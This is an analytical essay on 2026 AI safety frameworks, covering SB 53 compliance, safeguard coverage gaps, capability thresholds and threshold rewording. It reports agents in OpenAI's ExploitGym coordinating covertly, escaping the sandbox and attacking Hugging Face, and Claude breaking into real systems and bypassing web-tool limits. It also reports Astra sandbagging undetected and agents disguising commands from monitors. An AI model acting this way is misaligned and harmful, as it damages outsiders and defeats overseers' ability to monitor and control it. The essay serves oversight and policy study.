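SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so unclear wording in a framework can become a legal question. This happened within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required.

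The complaint concerned safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did have measures against misuse by customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company held back full access for automated use at scale and limited high-risk cybersecurity work to vetted professionals.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown such autonomy in tests and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted its framework was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group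 Encode, said in response that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

A table in the web version of OpenAI's deep research card, which appears to summarise the framework, shows how the two sides could disagree. In one column, the dangers from a High model include the compromise of OpenAI's own systems "via long-range autonomy". The next column lists the safeguards, including "High-standard misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment", and doesn't mention autonomy. On the critics' reading, the second column is the rule, so a High rating is enough to require the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards are for the danger in the first column, so a model that can't act alone for long doesn't need them.

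The critics' reading seems closer to the wording. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a condition, it could easily have put it next to the requirement. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose reasonably well, but it makes the safeguard depend on autonomy, which the company admits it can't measure definitively. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new one fell below the relevant level of autonomy.

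The group also argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the launch. SB 53 would have allowed this, because a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Explaining the rule in the system card of the first model it affects is less convincing, because by then the company has a product ready to release.

SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That exception doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence if a court preferred the critics' reading. In February, the California Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than choosing a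 safety plan and being honest about it. But holding companies to their own plans gives them a reason to write vague ones.

### Does publication shorten the exposure period?

A duty to publish results by launch day can shorten the exposure period indirectly. If a company's framework calls for a test, the company would have to finish it before release or admit that it hadn't. If xAI had been required to publish Grok 4's biology scores on 9 July, it would also have had to say what it was doing about them, which would have given it a strong reason to have the filters ready.

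The effect depends on embarrassment and the fear of being caught in a false statement. SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from releasing a model after publishing alarming results, as long as the company's own framework allows the release. A summary can also be very short. Bankston called Google's six pages "meager", and critics said much the same of Meta's model card for Llama 4.

Publication duties reveal less about internal use. The 66-day exposure in the earlier timing example could fall entirely between two of the quarterly summaries sent to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public wouldn't see those summaries anyway. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on critical incidents, but with the details anonymised and combined.

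The European Commission can act more directly by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a report that reveals a dangerous gap could lead to an order that closes it. But people would be using the model while the Commission read the report and acted on it.

GPT-4o's flattery lasted less than a week because OpenAI was watching how people used the update and could restore the old version. The company published its full explanation on 2 May, after the rollback. Monitoring of this kind can also start before release, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require it during model training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared,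 said that the added cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might still be necessary.

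## Do safeguards reach every place where a model is used?

OpenAI already had monitors for training and evaluation when it asked California to require such monitoring, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

A model runs in many places besides the public product. Contractors rate its answers, testers try to make it misbehave, and employees use it in their own work, often through separate systems with separate settings. The earlier timing example was based on the simpler assumption that safeguards work everywhere as soon as staff install them.

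### Anthropic's contractor platforms

Anthropic pays large numbers of people to talk to its models and judge the answers, using what it calls human feedback platforms. From May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from these platforms. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

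The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no flagged conversations reached the staff who would normally review them. Someone might have noticed from the logs that the models were answering dangerous questions, but without logs it looked as if nobody on the platforms had asked about weapons.

Outside vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to get harmful answers out of a model.

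To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

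The review is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful attacker. An attacker with a red-teaming job would have had a good excuse for asking about pathogens, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that group. If five of those 378 had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise dangerous questions phrased innocently.

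Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, without having considered the platforms as a possible source of risk. In August it raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, since a gap that also disables logging can last until somebody happens to look for it.

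If the models of that period could have helped someone make a weapon, the exposure on these platforms lasted about eleven months. That is five times the worst case in the timing example, even though Anthropic acted before it was sure the models were dangerous.

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They had access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

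### The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in

ExploitGym tests hacking ability. An agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment it intended to keep separate from the internet and its own systems. Staff left off the filters that stop customers from using the models for serious hacking.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

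Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden data but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

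OpenAI's technical report includes a detailed chronology, and several of the warnings came well before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | One team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during an ExploitGym run | An alert went off, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
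| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and found new routes to the internet | OpenAI did not detect the breach |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 17 July | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether a newly announced intrusion had affected its data |
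| 19–20 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests and then to connect their own agents to the break-in |

OpenAI ran the test partly to decide which safeguards the models would need at release, but the test was itself a use of the models. An agent that can break out of a sandbox is at least as dangerous during a hacking test as afterwards, and the test gives it a reason to try. OpenAI had tied many of its protections to public release, so the models had the fewest safeguards when staff knew least about what the models could do.

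Turning off misuse filters for such a test makes sense, since a model that refuses to hack will get a low score however capable it is. There is much less reason to turn off monitoring, because software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff when it strays from its task needn't change the score. In a later test based on the incident, OpenAI kept its safeguards in an observation-only mode.

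OpenAI's monitoring coverage might have looked high as a share of total activity because of the monitoring it already had elsewhere, but it was zero on ExploitGym. A high overall share is weak evidence of safety if the unmonitored part is a test in which thousands of agents are trying to break into systems.

### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the break-in. In one test, giving a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software reduced its tendency to attack nearby systems, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. A hundredfold cut would reduce 700 attacking agents to seven. Seven agents could still do damage, but this attack depended on many agents sharing their discoveries, so it might never have got going with so few.

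OpenAI also tested its monitors on records of the incident and found that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI tested the monitoring system it had in late August, after staff had studied the incident closely and used what they learned to improve their monitoring of this sort of behaviour.

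Wijk and colleagues didn't check OpenAI's report, which was outside the scope of their investigation, but their findings give its claim about monitoring some support. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to find. However, in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent successfully disguised a command it was running. These disguises were all small in scale, but a monitor that looked only at recorded commands could have missed them.

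An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, someone looked into an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI has since tightened its rules and now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's outbound connections on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another version from the same family, which the emergency halt had missed because it had little traffic.

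### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that built them. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. Like OpenAI, it had run the models without the safeguards it uses on released products, and it concluded that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

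In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first scan had missed, and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search that covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The missed set is also a reason for some caution about the contractor review, since the search and the review both relied on an AI system to find the relevant transcripts.

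Outside testers had a similar problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. This time the internet access was deliberate. AISI allowed it in cyber tests at the time but no longer does.

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for opening web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says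 Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. They are also less clearly failures of coverage, since the limits on the web tool, for example, were switched on and Claude found a way around them. But Anthropic was again using its models where they could affect outsiders, and it took a while to notice what they had done. The White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and that the incidents were over by the time the company disclosed them.

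*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from weak and strong models alike. A rule that reserved protections for the most dangerous capabilities would probably not have covered Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. But tests without the live web are less realistic and make it harder to learn how an agent will behave on real websites. The ban also applies only to evaluations, while some of the actions Anthropic disclosed came from internal use.

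### Are these just engineering mistakes?

One could defend the frameworks by arguing that these were ordinary engineering errors, such as a wrong setting or a connection left open, and that they would have undermined a rule based on deployment stage just as badly. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a close critic, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those described in the August Risk Report, and was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic disclosed them.

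For the contractor platforms, this defence is mostly right. Anthropic meant its classifiers to protect its deployed models, and a stage rule would have relied on the same software with the same faulty setting. But the framework also included a check that could have caught the error. The February Risk Report was meant to examine safeguards as well as models, yet it left out a system with some 50,000 users. A company that organises its safety work around what each model can do may never list all the ways people can reach those models.

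The defence works less well for the Hugging Face break-in. The unknown flaws in the software service were an engineering problem, but OpenAI had chosen where to use its monitors and had not included this test. A different rule could have changed that choice, and OpenAI has since adopted one. It requires OpenAI to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tool use. The new rule still depends on capability, so staff must estimate a model's capability before they have finished testing it. They could make a fair guess in a case like this one, since the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

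The mistakes also mattered because the models were capable; an open internet connection does little harm if the model can't do much with it. In its later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing its task. Better network settings would have prevented the break-ins, but they wouldn't have changed either tendency. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect tighter security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

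The companies had good reasons for many of the exceptions they made, but exceptions are easy to forget, and a framework that schedules the next capability test doesn't necessarily schedule a check on them. Someone should notice when an assessment passes its due date, but the contractor gap had no such date. OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face's own announcement, and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came three days later.

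## Have developers recognised in time that a threshold was crossed?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached one of their own thresholds. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, slowed a model down for several weeks and then released it. Anthropic argued for most of the year that it was below its threshold for automated research, then told investors in November that it had reached that threshold.

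### Astra and the Critical level

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. It based the decision on test results that were only a few days old and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model reaches Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

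| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Between late July and mid-August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may be Critical, and stops any internal work on it that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Many Astra projects are still on hold, as is OpenAI's largest planned training run |
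| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra broadly |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a test that supports the rating |

OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its Astra model is the strongest case so far of a capability trigger slowing development. It may also be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

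But the Hugging Face break-in had also just happened, so it is hard to separate its effects from those of crossing the threshold. In September, OpenAI described the two-week training pause as a response to the break-in, which didn't involve Astra. The threshold's effect is clearer in the work that OpenAI stopped on 7 August. Either cause could explain OpenAI's decision about the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down.

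The length of the delay is also unclear, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether the company would hold back for long under commercial pressure. Customers had the model 27 days after the first announcement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI finished the necessary work quickly or settled for what it could finish in that time.

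### Was the rating right?

OpenAI had good evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that were new to the testers.

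Human experts then tried Astra on harder targets. It built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

These results are impressive, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, and the definition of Critical requires "many" protected systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. If it didn't, it gave its own product the stricter rating in a doubtful case, which a company concerned only with sales would not have done.

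AISI's later test supports OpenAI's judgement. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over this network. AISI had hardened it and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

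The test conditions favoured the attacker because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but no evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do. It also came late for a second assessment, three months after the release.

### Two days from rating to release

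The first Critical rating came two days before a broad launch, which is odd because such a rating is supposed to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI would argue that it had treated Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August, so it tested the model and built the safeguards at the same time. That approach is sensible. In the earlier timing example, the developer finished testing before building safeguards and needed 81 days. If OpenAI had waited for its firm finding on 1 September and the safeguards had still taken 27 days, it would have either launched on 28 September or launched on time with weaker protections.

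By the launch, it had done a fair amount:

- **Refusals.** In tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that look risky get a version of its behaviour that refuses more.
- **Monitoring.** Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, for outside customers as well as staff, and can stop it.
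- **Internal controls.** OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and made an alignment test compulsory before internal use.
- **Access.** Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first. More defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Fortune (2026) described the first group as a handful of partners. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own systems.

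Astra also behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test that OpenAI built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the kind that had led to the break-in. The test gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Still, OpenAI had restarted the large training run and decided that its safeguards were good enough before the rating of 1 September, and the rating didn't lead to any further check. Outsiders had almost no time to object to the safeguards before customers were using the model, because OpenAI published the detailed test results in the system card at launch. OpenAI also had to judge those safeguards against a Critical standard that its framework still didn't spell out.

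There may have been some exposure inside the company as well. Astra probably had its hacking ability before staff noticed it, and before 7 August OpenAI did not require monitoring every time the model used tools. Nobody has published an estimate of how long Astra had the ability before that requirement began.

The next rating could be harder to get right, because a capability trigger depends on tests that a model like Astra could fail deliberately. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers instructed it to do badly in a capability test and evade detection, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. In ordinary tests, Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor.

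### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to test for than hacking ability, because one way to meet it is for the whole company's progress to double in speed. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the speed would fit two years of growth into one, making it 81-fold.

Doubling the rate takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still only triples, as in the policy's normal year, efficiency has to grow 27-fold instead of the usual threefold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of efficiency gains in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) similarly estimates that these gains would have to come about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments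 matter equally, so with the same number of chips, the speed of these gains rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour.

On these assumptions, the overall speed-up from multiplying labour by *L* is:

overall speed-up = (1 + √*L*) ÷ 2

If AI made every researcher twice as productive, overall progress would be about 20% faster. Cotra thinks that doubling the rate of progress might now take around a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, because the easier ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That would work out to overall progress at 2.2 times the normal rate, but people are poor judges of their own speed, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

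To judge whether the threshold has been crossed, Anthropic also compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI were contributing little to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also look likely to lead to further acceleration. The choice of which period to treat as normal turned out to matter, because a company could pass or fail these tests depending on it.

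### From Opus 4.6 to the August report

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's first Risk Report rates the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research as very low |
| 8 July | The current wording of the policy takes effect |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in the second Risk Report |
| 14 August | The second report puts the speed-up from AI below a factor of two |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR examines Anthropic's internal data |
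| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened once, and that it may imminently meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes two documents on Anthropic's progress |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new Mythos 5.2 model doesn't meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

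Before the February rewrite, Anthropic's main question was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. As its tests saturated, it relied more on asking its own staff. Its first Risk Report used a survey of employees who worked with the model as part of the argument that the risk was very low.

METR reviewed that argument and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were crude, and earlier METR research had shown that people give badly calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

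METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests. Anthropic had reached the right answer on weak grounds. Weak grounds do little harm when a model is far below a threshold, but they leave a company poorly equipped to notice when a model is approaching it. METR recommended more leading indicators of AI progress.

The cause of any speed-up was also hard to establish. When Mythos Preview turned out to be much better than its predecessors, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and said they had made the advances without much help from AI. According to a passage quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, this was Anthropic's most direct evidence, but also the part it was least able to prove in public because the details were sensitive.

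In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to the next model, Mythos 5, and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that conclusion on background information as well as the tests, and said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

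By August, Anthropic had leading indicators, which according to its public report pointed to a less than twofold speed-up. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In the policy's example, where 81-fold growth in a year counts as double, a factor of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold.

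"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but few readers would guess from it how close the company was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

### METR's estimate

METR's second review was far more thorough. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and internal AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

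The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of this change, about 1.7 in a system card, rose to about 1.9 once METR added recent unreleased models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Someone who looked only at public models could still have attributed the change to a single jump.

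| Version of the estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well.

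The lower figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Anthropic has clearly crossed the line. Anthropic's scores may have been too low in the earlier period, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic also seems to have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, and that period is a poor baseline if it was unusual.

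METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so other work may not have sped up as much.

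Even well-informed outsiders had not predicted this. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. METR could describe where a redaction mattered but not what it covered, and said readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check.

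The company has a good reason for redacting at least some of the material. If AI is speeding up AI research, publishing how it does so might speed up everyone else's research too. But the same argument would justify more secrecy as the danger grows and outsiders need the information more.

### Had the July models already crossed it?

METR's other November document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR's researchers agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

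These judgements are consistent, because the threshold is meant to prompt preparation before the danger becomes serious. Crossing it in July would mean that Anthropic had less time to prepare than it thought, not that anyone came to harm. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded on 6 November, without having seen the unredacted report, that Anthropic had passed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic agreed that the threshold was met, but for a different reason. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

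Whether Anthropic recognised this in time depends on whether the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the company took 118 days to say so. If only models it has yet to finish will cross it, the announcement gave advance warning. Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when. Its redactions from METR's assessment include its forecasts for future models.

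Allowing an expectation to count is a good feature of the rule, because benchmark results come out after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will always be late. Anthropic, for example, admitted in the second version of its filing to investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

### What meeting the threshold required

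Anthropic didn't have to stop. Under its policy for this stage, the company plans to do ambitious security research and to check its models' alignment systematically, using adversarial tests and tools that examine a model's inner workings. It wants its own staff and systems to be better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. It also plans to keep central records of critical AI development.

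That last project addresses a danger that Anthropic described to investors. As Claude does more of the company's research, Anthropic may lose track of some processes so much that people would struggle to understand and control them. The target date for the records is 1 January 2027, 52 days after the announcement. If the threshold was crossed in July, that is about five and a half months later.

Anthropic's promises to delay development could also apply now, but they depend on how far ahead its rivals are and how good their protections are. The company told investors it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Writing two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

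OpenAI's trigger led to stronger action than Anthropic's. A suspected Critical rating led OpenAI to stop some work within a day, while Anthropic's announcement mainly started projects already on its list. But stopping work on one dangerous model is easier than responding to a change in the speed of a whole company. Withholding Mythos 5.2 couldn't have removed the danger, since Anthropic didn't think that model had crossed the threshold.

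### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

Anthropic has reworded several of its rules shortly before they would have been tested. Some, but not all, of the changes appear to lower the standard.

In May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements. The company no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. The change was arguably reasonable, because stopping a trusted employee is one of the hardest problems in security, and ASL-3 was aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without a government's resources. A standard that included such insiders might have been impossible to meet on time.

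The timing is suspicious because the change freed Anthropic from having to show that it could stop these insiders, delay ASL-3 or admit that it fell short. The argument that insiders are hard to stop was just as valid months earlier, when Anthropic could have made the change with no launch near.

Anthropic changed its AI research threshold more than once. In February 2026, just as it was becoming hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the existing threshold, Anthropic replaced that threshold, which was based on an entry-level researcher, with one based on large teams of top researchers. The new threshold is, on its face, much higher. Anthropic kept one of the protections attached to the old threshold, the sabotage reports on its most capable models.

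The definition of faster progress, by contrast, became easier to meet. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year over its baseline period, 2018 to 2024. Doubling that rate meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year, whereas the current example requires only 81-fold growth. If the ninefold figure is right for a normal year, METR's estimate of 1.9 implies growth of about 65-fold, and even the top of its interval implies about 470-fold. Anthropic would probably not have met its threshold in November under the old number. The conversion is rough because METR measured benchmark scores rather than effective compute, but the gap is large.

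Anthropic's July exception for steady or slowing progress makes sense if the danger is self-reinforcing acceleration. It makes less sense for the danger the company described to investors, because people can lose track of research that AI systems are doing even if the research isn't speeding up.

The third change, in May 2026, concerned new types of chemical and biological weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test was whether a model could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. In the new version, the test is whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist.

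Testers should find the new question easier to answer because they can compare a model with leading specialists, but can't safely find out how many people an invented virus would kill. But "significantly help" sounds like a lower bar than doing the job of one of the few hundred best people in the world. A model could greatly help a weapons team without being able to do that job. The change also came only weeks before METR published its test of Mythos 5, so a suspicious reader could think it was meant to accommodate the next model.

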